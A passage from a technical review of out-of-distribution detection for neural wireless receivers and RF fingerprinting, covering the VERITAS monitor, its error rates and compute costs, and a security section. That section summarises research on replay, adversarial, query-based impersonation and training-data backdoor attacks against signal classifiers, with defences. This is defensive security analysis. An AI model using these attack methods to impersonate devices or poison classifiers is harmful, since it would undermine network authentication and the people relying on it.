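The classifier labels both devices B. This is wrong for A, but no detector that relies on this feature can flag A's signals, because they look exactly as B's used to. A good detector will instead flag B's correctly labeled signals, because they are unlike anything in the training data.

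Akrout, Feriani and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications*, provide the terms for this. They write the joint distribution of inputs and labels as

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X)

Covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of inputs, while concept shift changes P(Y | X), the correct label for a given input. In the example, the correct label for a measurement of 3% changed from B to A, which is a concept shift. A detector that examines only the inputs can't find a concept shift unless the inputs also change.

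Some researchers, including Mondal and Sundaramoorthi in their work on fingerprinting, want every departure from training flagged. They can argue that B's correct label was luck, because if the new receiver had weakened Q by 2% instead, B would have measured 1% and received A's label. An operator with no labelled signals from the new receiver can't tell which change occurred, so the careful choice is to distrust both devices.

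The opposing view is that a detector should flag only changes that harm the output. In *Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning Aided Receivers in Dynamic Channels*, Uzlaner, Raviv and colleagues (2024) argue that a neural receiver need not adapt to every change in the channel, and that frequent retraining is resource-intensive and ineffective.

Flagging only harm requires a way to measure harm without knowing the right answer. Communication receivers can do this in two ways. Packets contain checksums that reveal most decoding errors, and a traditional receiver can decode the same signal for comparison. A fingerprinting network usually has neither option, because nothing in the signal independently confirms which device sent it. Flagging only harm is therefore much easier for receivers than for authentication.

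### How VERITAS detects a new channel

VERITAS puts both views into one system. A detector looks for any change in the channel, and a second test then decides whether the change matters. It works as follows:

1. The monitor collects the pilots from three consecutive frames, which last 30 milliseconds in total. Pilots are symbols that the receiver knows in advance, so unexpected changes in them reveal the channel and the noise.
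2. A network with about 712,000 weights converts the pilots into 256 features.
3. An OOD detector compares these features with those of the training signals and either accepts the channel as known or flags it.
4. A flag starts the traditional receiver, which processes the same frames as DeepRx.
5. A comparator counts how many bits each receiver is unsure about. If DeepRx is unsure about more bits, VERITAS starts retraining it. Otherwise the traditional receiver switches off again.
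6. After DeepRx has been retrained, engineers must also retrain the monitor so that it treats the new channel as known.

The monitor's network learns from groups of three inputs. Two of them, the anchor a and the positive p, come from the same condition (such as the same speed), and the negative n comes from another. For their features, training minimises

max(‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 1, 0)

Triplet loss pulls signals from the same condition together and pushes signals from different conditions apart, until a signal's squared distance to one from another condition exceeds its squared distance to one from its own condition by at least 1. The loss requires at least two classes, so when DeepRx had learned only profile D, Soltani and colleagues created a second class from uniform random noise.

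Each known condition j has a centre c_j, the average of its training features, and a radius r_j that covers 95% of them. For a new signal with features y, the detector finds the K nearest training features. A neighbour y_k from condition j supports accepting the signal if

‖y − c_j‖ ≤ ‖y_k − c_j‖ and ‖y − c_j‖ ≤ r_j

The new signal must be inside the radius and at least as close to the centre as its neighbour is. The detector accepts the signal if this holds for even one neighbour. Raising K therefore reduces false alarms but makes the detector more likely to accept a signal from an unfamiliar channel, as the results for delay spread show.

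| Delay spread | Flagged with K = 5 | Flagged with K = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ns (known) | 20% | 6% |
| 50 ns (known) | 20% | 4% |
| 80 ns (known) | 19% | 4% |
| 200 ns (new) | 61% | 38% |
| 400 ns (new) | 78% | 60% |

Soltani and colleagues report a headline detection rate of 78% for delay spread. This matches the 400 ns result with K = 5, a setting that raises false alarms on about a fifth of known signals. In their conclusion, they report 69%, close to the average of the 200 and 400 ns results at the same setting. With false alarms near 5%, the monitor misses 40% of signals at 400 ns, the only delay spread in the test at which DeepRx performed worse than the traditional receiver.

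The monitor did much better on the other two changes. With K = 15, it flagged about 97% of signals from profiles A, B and C and at least 98% of signals at new speeds, with a false alarm rate of about 5% or less. Soltani and colleagues argue that these are hard tests because only one condition changes at a time. But all the signals come from one simulator that doesn't include ageing hardware, interference or slow drift, so the results don't show how well the monitor handles those conditions.

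### The same flags scored in two ways

Whether a detector should flag every change or only harmful ones affects its measured error rates, even when its decisions stay the same. At 3 m/s, the monitor flags nearly every signal, yet DeepRx still outperforms the traditional receiver. On profile E, the monitor flags few signals, and DeepRx again does well. If the aim is to flag every change, the monitor succeeds at 3 m/s but misses the change on profile E. If the aim is to flag only harmful changes, its flags at 3 m/s are false alarms and its decisions on profile E are correct.

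The table below weights every speed or profile equally and uses K = 15. Soltani and colleagues don't state a precise flag rate for profile E, but its features completely overlap with those of profile D, so the calculation assumes 5% for both.

| Test | What should raise a flag | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Any new speed | 98% | 3% |
| Speed | Speeds where DeepRx is worse | 98% | 27% |
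| Channel profile | Any new profile | 74% | 5% |
| Channel profile | Profiles where DeepRx is worse | 97% | 5% |

Whether a profile is harmful depends on signal strength. Below about 12 dB, DeepRx was still the better receiver on profiles A, B and C. Under a strict harm-only standard, the flags on these profiles would be false alarms at six of the eleven signal strengths in the test.

Soltani and colleagues call a change harmful if DeepRx does worse than the traditional receiver. By this definition, DeepRx could lose much of its accuracy in a new channel without the change counting as harmful, as long as it still did at least as well as the traditional receiver. That is sensible for choosing between two receivers, but it would hide a decline from an operator who needs a fixed error rate.

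### Deciding whether to retrain

The comparator in VERITAS treats a bit as uncertain if its probability of being 1 lies between 0.1 and 0.9. At 20 m/s and 20 dB, DeepRx produced 680,000 uncertain bits out of 4.5 million, while the traditional receiver produced 6,000. DeepRx also had the higher error rate, so the comparator correctly signaled that retraining was needed.

The comparator decides after each 10-millisecond frame, and it was right for 86% of frames in the profile tests, 93.3% in the speed tests and 94.8% in the delay-spread tests. Most mistakes occurred where the two receivers had similar error rates. At 20 m/s and 6 dB, however, it was wrong every time, which left in place a receiver that made 14 more errors per 1,000 bits. Soltani and colleagues consider this increase small. Error correction might remove the extra errors, but their simulation didn't include it.

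A more serious weakness is that counting uncertain bits misses confident mistakes. Suppose a neural receiver decodes 1,000 bits with high confidence and gets 70 wrong, while the traditional receiver is unsure about 100 bits and makes 10 errors, all among those bits. The comparator would select the neural receiver, although it makes seven times as many mistakes. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026) reports one failure scenario at high SNR in which about 7% of bits were confidently wrong.

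Confident errors are also hard to correct. If a receiver assigns log-odds of 6 to the wrong bit value, a correction that can change the log-odds by at most 2 leaves the bit wrong. *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* rules out such limited corrections for this reason and instead uses a switch back to a classical receiver. The two detectors and the switch add less than 5% to the neural receiver's processing time. The detectors rely on related statistics, so they may fail together, and the study suggests that an OOD classifier trained on the received signal could help.

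### What the monitor saves

Soltani and colleagues compare VERITAS with retraining DeepRx on a fixed schedule. They assume that each retraining makes five passes over 300 frames and uses about 4 billion arithmetic operations per frame per pass, or about 6,000 billion in total. The VERITAS monitor uses 1.193 billion operations for each group of three frames, so it can check about 5,000 groups, or 150 seconds of signal, with the computation needed for one retraining.

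Running the monitor takes only 2% as much computation as retraining every 3 seconds. If retraining every ten minutes would be enough, the monitor takes four times as much computation as retraining. These comparisons leave out any retraining that VERITAS triggers. They also leave out the airtime needed to transmit the known bits that retraining requires. Saving that airtime could justify a monitor even when it needs more computation than retraining.

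In the published figures, the traditional receiver and the comparator together need about 0.009 billion operations for the same three frames, less than 1% of what the monitor needs. On these figures, dropping the OOD detector and comparing the two receivers all the time would take less computation. The detector might still be worth running if a real traditional receiver takes far more power than the simulated one, or if the detector catches confident errors that the comparator misses. Soltani and colleagues didn't test the second possibility.

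### Monitoring from inside the receiver

A monitor can also use DeepRx's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while decoding, which avoids training a second network. Scores from image classification that use each class's average features as reference points don't suit DeepRx, because it has too many possible outputs to treat each as a class. In Soltani and colleagues' simulation, it processes 3,600 bits at a time, which gives 2³⁶⁰⁰ possible outputs.

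One way around this is to cluster the activations of training signals and flag any signal that falls outside every cluster. In a simulated test with a delay spread of 1,000 ns, a baseline that averaged the activations in each of the network's channels accepted 15.6% of OOD signals. A refined version that used the whole distribution of activations accepted only two OOD signals, but its false-alarm rate, the share of known signals it rejected, was 21.0%, compared with 8.2% for the baseline. Without a comparison at equal false-alarm rates, it isn't clear that the refinement separates known from unfamiliar radio channels any better.

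The clusters were weak. With settings that left few signals unclustered, nearly all the signals fell into one large cluster. The activations changed smoothly with SNR instead of forming separate groups, which makes sense because noise at a receiver increases gradually.

Measuring distance has since proved more useful than clustering. The best single detector averages the activations in each network channel and computes their Mahalanobis distance from those of known signals. Early layers of DeepRx work better for this than late ones. Adding SNR information improves AUROC only slightly and inconsistently.

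This detector detects long delay spreads reliably but high speeds poorly, whereas the VERITAS monitor was much better at detecting new speeds than new delay spreads. The test conditions differed, since 1,000 ns is a much larger change than 400 ns. Input length may also matter. Movement at 3 m/s can shift a 3.5 GHz carrier by 35 Hz, which rotates the phase by about 13° over the 1 ms that DeepRx processes at once, but by more than a full turn over the 30 ms that the VERITAS monitor uses.

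### A foundation model moved from a highway to a town

A foundation model trained on many kinds of data might make fewer errors in a new place. The July 2026 study *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* tests whether such a model can at least detect that a place is new. The model combines images from a base station's cameras with measurements of the radio channel. The test treats four simulated base stations along a highway as known and five in a town as OOD.

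The detector joins the image and channel features into one vector z of length one. For each known base station k, it averages the training vectors and rescales the result to get a prototype μ_k. The confidence score is the largest of the softmax probabilities

p_k = exp(z·μ_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z·μ_j / τ)

Here τ is a temperature, as in ODIN, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar place.

At temperatures of 10 or more, the AUROC was 0.882 and the FPR95 was about 46%. Using only the similarity to the nearest prototype gave an AUROC of 0.875 and an FPR95 of 55.8%. At high temperatures the score also depends on the average similarity, as with ODIN, so the improvement comes from taking the other three base stations into account. At a temperature of 0.1, the results were worse than with the nearest prototype alone.

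Most of the information came from the cameras. The AUROC was about 0.83 with images alone and about 0.67 with radio measurements alone. The radio-only figure is more relevant to a classifier without a camera, and it is low for such a large change of scenery.

The study recommends that the model withhold its output outside the conditions it has learned, but it doesn't measure how much worse the model performs in the town. So we can't tell how many of the missed OOD inputs would have led to errors. The scenarios are also somewhat artificial, because an operator already knows whether a base station stands beside a highway or in a town. Gradual changes at one site, such as new buildings or growing trees, would be a more useful test.

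### Alternatives to detection

Broader training data can prevent some of these failures. DeepRx did well on easy channels after training only on hard ones. An example from MathWorks broadens DeepRx's training data by choosing the SNR, delay spread, maximum Doppler shift and pilot settings at random. Akrout and colleagues describe two other approaches that also need no data from the new channel. One trains the network to produce features that stay the same across channels, and the other changes the learning procedure.

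The training range is still a limit. Soltani and colleagues trained DeepRx at 18 to 20 m/s and tested it at lower speeds, but not at 40 m/s.

Channel correction, or equalisation, undoes the channel's effect before the signal reaches the network, as Gritsenko and colleagues partly did for Wi-Fi. It divides each narrow frequency band by a pilot-based estimate of the channel. But where the channel weakens a band to a tenth of its amplitude, the division multiplies the noise power by 100. The corrected signal then has uneven noise across bands, which may be unfamiliar to the network.

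This method also needs pilots, which are known symbols in the transmission. 5G receivers and fingerprinting systems that use a standard preamble have them, but a modulation classifier that monitors unfamiliar transmissions often doesn't. In fingerprinting, correction can also remove part of the fingerprint.

Retraining is the most direct remedy for a lasting change in the channel because it adapts the network to the new conditions. Akrout and colleagues note that labelled data from the new channel may not be available, and that adaptation may take too long for a system that must respond in real time. A 5G transmitter can provide labels by sending known bits. Labelling is harder for an authentication system because each label must identify the device that sent the signal, and the new channel has put that identity in doubt. The system would have to confirm the identity by another method, such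 as a cryptographic key, before using the signal for training.

A system can also keep a traditional method available. Obeed and Jian (2025) train a network to choose between a traditional and a neural receiver for each block of OFDM signal. The network learns which receiver is likely to do better, so there is no need to define which signals are OOD. However, it is also trained on a limited set of channels and may choose badly in a new one. The traditional receiver is at least a safe default. RF fingerprinting has no equally good fallback in the signal itself, so a detector there can only pass the decision to another form of authentication.

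## Security evidence: jammers, rogue devices and adaptive attackers

The harm from failing to flag an out-of-distribution signal depends on how the rest of the system uses the classifier's label. The error can be trivial in a spectrum survey but serious when the label determines which devices may join a network.

### From a wrong label to a wrong action

Shi and colleagues give explicit decision rules for radios that share a band. An in-network radio listens, classifies what it receives and then acts on the label:

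- Out-network user: stay silent, because these users have priority.
- Idle: transmit.
- In-network user: share the time slots.
- Jammer: transmit with a different modulation, usually at a lower data rate.

When several radios compete for the same slots, those that report an idle channel go first and those that report a jammer go last. The classifier's confidence breaks ties.

If the classifier labels an unknown jammer an out-network user, nearby radios stop transmitting, although they could have continued at a lower rate. If the label is "idle" instead, a radio close to the jammer competes for slots on equal terms with radios whose channels are clear. If its wrong label has a higher confidence score than their correct ones, that radio wins the slots and may lose its packets.

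A detector helps only if the radio responds correctly to the signals it flags. In the test of unknown modulations, every unknown signal was a jammer, so treating unknown signals as jammers was always correct. In a real band, an unknown signal could come from an out-network user with new equipment. A radio that treated it as a jammer would transmit over a user it should protect.

Shi and colleagues simulated 100 in-network users, two out-network users and two jammers in a 50-metre square. With an error-free classifier, the in-network users delivered 40,578 packets and every out-network transmission succeeded. With random labels, the in-network users delivered 14,563 packets and the out-network success rate fell to 80%. With the trained classifier, they delivered 38,477 packets and every out-network transmission again succeeded.

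In another run, unknown signal types reduced the packet count from 40,616 to 34,236, a loss of 16%. Some of this loss may come from the jammers' interference rather than detection errors, because the higher figure also appears among the results without jamming. In the first setting, jamming reduced the packet count by 6% even with an error-free classifier. The simulation didn't include a run with unknown jammers and no detector, so it doesn't show how much the detector helps.

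*Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* (Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric, 2020) studies a receiver whose neural network decides from I/Q samples whether a transmitter is authorised. A single wrong acceptance can be enough to let a rogue device in, unless the receiver also requires a secret key that the device lacks.

### Threats in order of the attacker's knowledge

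An attack doesn't have to involve an OOD signal. Whether it does depends on the classifier's task and on how much the attacker knows.

| Threat | What the attacker knows | OOD for a modulation classifier? | OOD for a fingerprinting network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental interference | There is no attacker | Only if the waveform is new | Usually, because the device is not on the list |
| Unlisted device that does not imitate | Little or nothing | Only if the waveform is new | Yes, but noise may hide the difference |
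| Replay | A recording of a genuine signal | Usually not | Slightly, because a second radio adds its own flaws |
| Adaptive attacker | The classifier, the detector or its replies | Not necessarily | Yes, but the attacker tries to make the difference undetectable |

A jammer that sends ordinary QPSK is the clearest example of what out-of-distribution detection can miss. A modulation classifier correctly labels the signal QPSK, and a detector has no basis for flagging it. The transmission is dangerous because of its purpose, which the waveform may not reveal.

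An unlisted device can also claim a false identity without copying another device's hardware. In *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* (2024), five rogue devices claimed the identity of an authorised one. Outdoors, a detector based on power-amplifier distortion reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.918 for one based on spectrograms. This is encouraging, but the test apparently covered only false identity claims, not copied fingerprints.

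An adaptive attacker has more freedom than these devices. A detector reduces the hundreds of numbers in a window to one score, so many different waveforms get the same score. The attacker can look for a waveform that serves the attack and scores below the threshold.

### Replay

To replay a signal, an attacker records a genuine transmission and sends it again. With G_t for the target's hardware and G_a for the attacker's, the receiver gets

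y = h₂ \* G_a(h₁ \* G_t(x) + n₁) + n₂

A replayed signal still contains the target's fingerprint, but it has passed through two channels and a second set of hardware, and it carries noise from both transmissions. If the recording and the replay each have an SNR of 20 dB, the combined SNR is about 17 dB. Karunaratne and colleagues say that simple replay has limited success because the second radio disturbs the fingerprint, and Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) give the same explanation in *Replicating the Signature*. This protection is weaker when the attacker has a more precise radio, which adds less distortion.

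A modulation classifier can't detect replayed signals because replay preserves the modulation. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to recognise the jammer's hardware. They used 1,000 simulated 64-QAM signals at 18 dB and represented the hardware effect as a fixed phase rotation, using 17 angles from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 11.25. The network identified the correct angle 97.2% of the time.

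This result is weak evidence about real replay attacks. A fixed rotation omits amplifier distortion, I/Q imbalance and frequency drift, and the carrier phase at a receiver normally changes from packet to packet. Training and testing used the same 17 angles, so the network was never tested on an unfamiliar device.

The accuracy is also suspiciously high. A 64-QAM constellation looks the same after a 90-degree rotation, so with equally likely symbols, rotations of 0, 90 and 180 degrees produce statistically identical signals. The 17 angles fall into eight such groups, so on entirely new signals a classifier could identify the right angle at most 47% of the time (8 in 17).

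The split between training and test data probably explains the difference. Shi and colleagues rotated each of 1,000 signals by every angle, then divided the resulting 17,000 signals into training and test sets. They do not say whether they kept all copies of a signal in the same set. If they split the signals at random, almost every test signal had rotated copies of itself in the training data.

### Small changes designed to fool a classifier

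Adversarial inputs contain small, calculated changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Albousayri and Hamdaoui distinguish two types of attack. A misclassification attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, and the usual harm is that an authorised device loses access. An impersonation attack succeeds only if the receiver identifies the attacker as one particular device, which could give the attacker access.

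Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested both on signals from ten LoRa devices.

| Attacker's knowledge | Type of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Calculated once for each packet | 87.2% of packets misclassified |
| Full | Refined repeatedly for each packet | 96.2% misclassified |
| Full | Refined repeatedly towards one device | Up to 98.9% classified as that device |
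| Neither the data nor the model | The same change for all packets | 88.2% misclassified by one type of network |
| Almost none, with several practical limits | The same change for all packets | 81.7% misclassified by another type |

The last row is the most worrying, because keeping the model secret gave the system little protection. But the success rate measures misclassification, not how often a rogue device would gain entry, and it includes packets that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack. Ma and colleagues also added the changes digitally at the classifier's input, which they describe as the worst case.

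The channel makes such attacks harder over the air. For a small change to the signal, the intended effect on the classifier is roughly proportional to the cosine of any phase rotation along the path. A 90-degree rotation removes the effect, and a 180-degree rotation reverses it. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) found that changes designed without accounting for the channel failed to fool a modulation classifier. Changes designed for the channel to one receiver fooled only that receiver, but a joint design could fool several at once.

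Attacks can also carry over from one task to another. *Adversarial Attacks on LoRa Device Identification and Rogue Signal Detection* (2023) examines one network that identifies devices and another that separates legitimate from rogue signals, and calls the transfer of attacks between them a major vulnerability. A rogue-signal detector therefore may not catch an attack that fools the device classifier. Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, extend this work to networks that do both tasks together and find them vulnerable too.

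In *To See or Not to See*, a survey of device fingerprinting, Feng and Sehatbakhsh (2025) judge existing attacks "largely unrealistic" because most rely on simulation and on extensive access to the model. The July 2026 study by Albousayri and Hamdaoui addresses part of that criticism. Their attacker has no access to the victim's receiver or classifier. It records the target with different hardware, estimates the target's hardware flaws, and reproduces those flaws in a new message sent over the air. Albousayri and Hamdaoui report success rates more than 80% above those of earlier attacks on Bluetooth devices.

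Their results also show a trade-off in fingerprinting. The flaws they measure stay much the same across receivers and channels. This stability lets the system still recognise a device after it moves, but an attacker can also measure the fingerprint from somewhere else.

The results so far come from simulations, stored recordings and testbeds, so they show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it to an operating network.

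### Attackers who learn from the detector's replies

The attack by Karunaratne and colleagues is a closer test of detection, because the target is an authenticator that accepts or rejects transmitters. The attacker learns only whether the receiver accepted each signal, not the network's design or scores. It adjusts its distortion by trial and error within a fixed limit.

In simulations with ten authorised transmitters, the authenticator initially accepted almost none of the attacker's signals at moderate and high SNRs in a simple noise-only channel. After the attacker had learned from the replies, the authenticator accepted nearly all of the attacker's signals at 20 dB and above. Karunaratne and colleagues also tested the attack with eight inexpensive software-defined radios and reported success rates above 90% under suitable channel conditions.

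The attack has practical weaknesses. It assumes the attacker can get fairly close to the authorised transmitters, so that the signal path doesn't reveal it. It also needs many replies, about 25,600 in the simple channel at 20 dB. An attacker could collect these in a day by making one attempt every 3.4 seconds, but would need 256 days if the receiver allowed only 100 attempts a day. Such a limit works only if the receiver can link the attempts, which is difficult when the attacker keeps changing its claimed identity.

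This is evidence against one authenticator and doesn't directly measure the weaknesses of energy, distance or reconstruction scores. A high AUROC on ordinary unknown signals also doesn't show that those scores would resist an adaptive attacker. In a suitable test, the attacker would know the detector's design, minimise the score while keeping its message readable, and transmit the result over the air.

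### Tests and defences

An early proposal for detecting adversarial signals used their peak-to-average power ratio:

PAPR = max |x|² / mean |x|²

Each modulation has a typical distribution of peak-to-average power ratios, which an adversarial change can disturb. In *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) tested for such changes by comparing the ratios of clean and altered signals. A second test compared how evenly the softmax probabilities were spread over the classes. Their example reverses the usual roles, since the defender is a jammer trying to recognise signals altered to fool its classifier.

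Both tests detected the only type of attack they were tried on, but they work on batches of signals, so a receiver that must accept or reject each packet needs a different test. Both use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the test to raise an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate, the gap must exceed about 27 percentage points with 50 signals in each batch, or 14 points with 200. If only a tenth of a batch is adversarial, the underlying gap is at most 10 points and the test will often miss it.

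An attacker who knows about the power test can also avoid it by rotating every sample by the same angle, which leaves the amplitudes, and therefore the ratio, unchanged. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) uses such rotations and makes a similar point about the power test.

Kim and colleagues propose a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no change smaller than

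R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. With p = 0.9, R is about 1.28σ. In practice, the system estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. It protects the label against small changes, but doesn't make the label correct. An unknown modulation can receive a perfectly stable wrong label, so this defence doesn't replace an OOD detector.

A newer defence removes the attacker's changes before classification, using a network trained to turn noisy signals into clean ones (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*). At the paper's fixed setting, the classifier correctly identified 70% of unattacked signals, choosing among 24 modulations at 10 dB. Under a standard attack of varying strength, accuracy was 37% to 42%. A gentler setting raised accuracy on unattacked signals to 80% but lowered it to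 34% to 38% under the same attack.

That is better than their comparison method, which trains the classifier on attacked signals, but the classifier still gets most attacked signals wrong. They don't describe an attack that takes the denoiser into account, and such an attack could do more damage. Because the denoiser pulls every input towards known signals, an OOD detector should examine the signal before denoising.

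### Backdoors in the training data

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a subtle pattern to some of the classifier's training signals and gives those signals a label of the attacker's choice. The trained network works normally unless a signal contains that pattern.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used small phase rotations as the pattern, in a classifier that distinguished 8PSK from 16-QAM. Altering 10% of the samples gave the attack a success rate above 90% at every SNR. Accuracy on ordinary signals barely changed, so routine testing wouldn't reveal the problem. Randomly rotating the data was a poor defence because it reduced accuracy on clean signals. Clustering the network's internal activations revealed the altered samples, even when there were few.

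That defence failed against a different pattern. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, simulated an attack that uses distortion from a power amplifier. It succeeded about 95% of the time at 8 dB with 5% of the training symbols altered, while two earlier attacks needed 12% and 15% for the same result. The classifier's accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2% of normal.

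| Defence | What would reveal the backdoor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an unusually small pattern that forces one label | An anomaly index above 2 | 0.92 to 1.13 |
| Disturb the input and check whether the label stays the same | Clearly lower entropy for triggered signals | 1.81, against 1.83 for clean signals |
| Cluster the internal activations | A separation score above 0.4 | About 0.07 |

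Salmi and Bogucka argue that a physical attack is more practical because the attacker distorts signals before anyone records them and doesn't have to break into the dataset. But their method also relabels the distorted signals, which requires some control over labelling, so the attack is most plausible where an operator trains on data from outside contributors.

Backdoors are a particular problem for OOD detection because the detector usually learns what counts as in-distribution from the same training data as the classifier. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, would store the features of the altered signals along with the rest, so a later signal with the same pattern could be accepted as in-distribution. The detector's reference data therefore need the same protection as the classifier's training data.

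### How many alarms are real

Even without an adaptive attacker, alarms are hard to use when threats are rare. Suppose a receiver examines 10,000 signals, 100 of them from rogue devices, and its detector accepts 95% of legitimate signals but misses a third of the rogue ones. It would raise about 495 false alarms while catching about 67 rogue signals.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
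| Rogue | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 562 | 9,438 | 10,000 |

Only 67 of the 562 alarms are real, or about 12%. In general, if a share π of signals is rogue, the detector catches a share d of them and it flags a share f of legitimate signals, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7%, without any loss of detection, for half the alarms here to be real. At the 5% rate, if one signal in 10,000 were rogue instead of one in 100, only about one alarm in 750 would be real. On the harder day of the POWDER experiment, the detector probably flagged 57% of known signals to catch 95% of unknown ones. At those rates, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real even if one signal in 100 were rogue.

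The detector is still useful because it reduces the rogue share of accepted signals from 1% to 0.35%. Whether this justifies 495 false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. If it triggers an automatic request for a second proof of identity, a false alarm may cause only a short delay. If it blocks a device or calls out a technician, the system is unworkable.

### Repeated observations

A receiver can wait for more evidence before it raises an alarm. For example, it could examine three windows from each transmission and raise an alarm only if it flags at least two. If the error rates are the same for each window, the benefit depends on whether the errors are independent.

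| Rule | Rogue transmissions caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 67 | 495 | 12% |
| Two of three, independent errors | 74 | 72 | 51% |
| Two of three, identical results in half of transmissions | 70 | 283 | 20% |
| Two of three, always identical results | 67 | 495 | 12% |

Averaging the scores has the same limit. If each score has variance s² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n scores is

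s² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.5, averaging 25 windows leaves 52% of the variance, about as much as averaging two independent ones.

Errors in consecutive windows are rarely independent. If a rogue device's hardware closely resembles an authorised device's, the resemblance will be present in every window, so testing more windows only repeats the mistake. Observations from different days or receivers should help more against changes in the channel. A second receiver also makes an attack harder, since Kim and colleagues found that an attack designed for one receiver didn't fool another unless it was designed for both.

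Repetition can also help the attacker. If an attacker needs only one acceptance and each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance, at least one of five attempts will succeed 87% of the time. A receiver should therefore keep a record of rejections instead of judging each attempt separately.

### Provoked false alarms

An attacker may want the detector to raise alarms. Adding interference to an authorised device's signal can make the signal look unfamiliar, which takes far less skill than imitating the device. The attacker can also send unfamiliar signals until the operator ignores the alarms or relaxes the threshold.

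Jammers can already block communication in systems without a detector, but adding one makes this easier if its response outlasts the interference. If a one-millisecond burst triggers a ten-minute lockout, the disruption lasts 600,000 times as long as the attack. A lockout based on claimed identity is worse, because a rogue device could claim to be an authorised one, fail the test on purpose and get the real device blocked.

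The safer response is to reject the individual signal and offer the device another way to prove its identity. Operators also need to recalibrate carefully, because if a system automatically learns from recent signals, an attacker could gradually introduce unusual ones until the system treats them as normal.

### Why not rely on cryptography?

In cryptographic authentication, a device proves that it holds a secret key, often by attaching a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the message and the key. If the method is sound, an attacker without the key can do little better than guess, and a guess at a 32-bit tag has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success. The fingerprint detector in the worked example lets through one rogue signal in three. Cryptography should therefore control access wherever devices can hold keys. A tag alone does not stop an attacker from simply replaying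 a recorded message, but adding a counter or a fresh challenge from the receiver does.

Feng and Sehatbakhsh give two reasons for wanting an alternative to cryptography. It uses power and storage that small devices may lack, and attackers can sometimes extract keys through physical access or side channels, such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Fingerprinting is done at the receiver and requires little or nothing from the transmitter. The argument about power and storage is weaker for devices that already encrypt their traffic.

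Cryptography also can't keep a channel free of interference or identify transmitters that don't authenticate themselves, such as jammers, faulty garage-door openers and unknown drones. To identify these signals, a receiver has to examine their waveforms.

The two methods work best together when someone has stolen a key. The thief passes the cryptographic check, but a fingerprint detector might flag the signal because it comes from the wrong hardware. However, the base rate is even lower in this case. If one transmission in 100,000 uses a stolen key, the detector in the example raises about 7,500 false alarms for each such transmission it catches. The check is practical only if the false-alarm rate is far lower or the response to an alarm is very simple, such as asking the device's owner to confirm a login.
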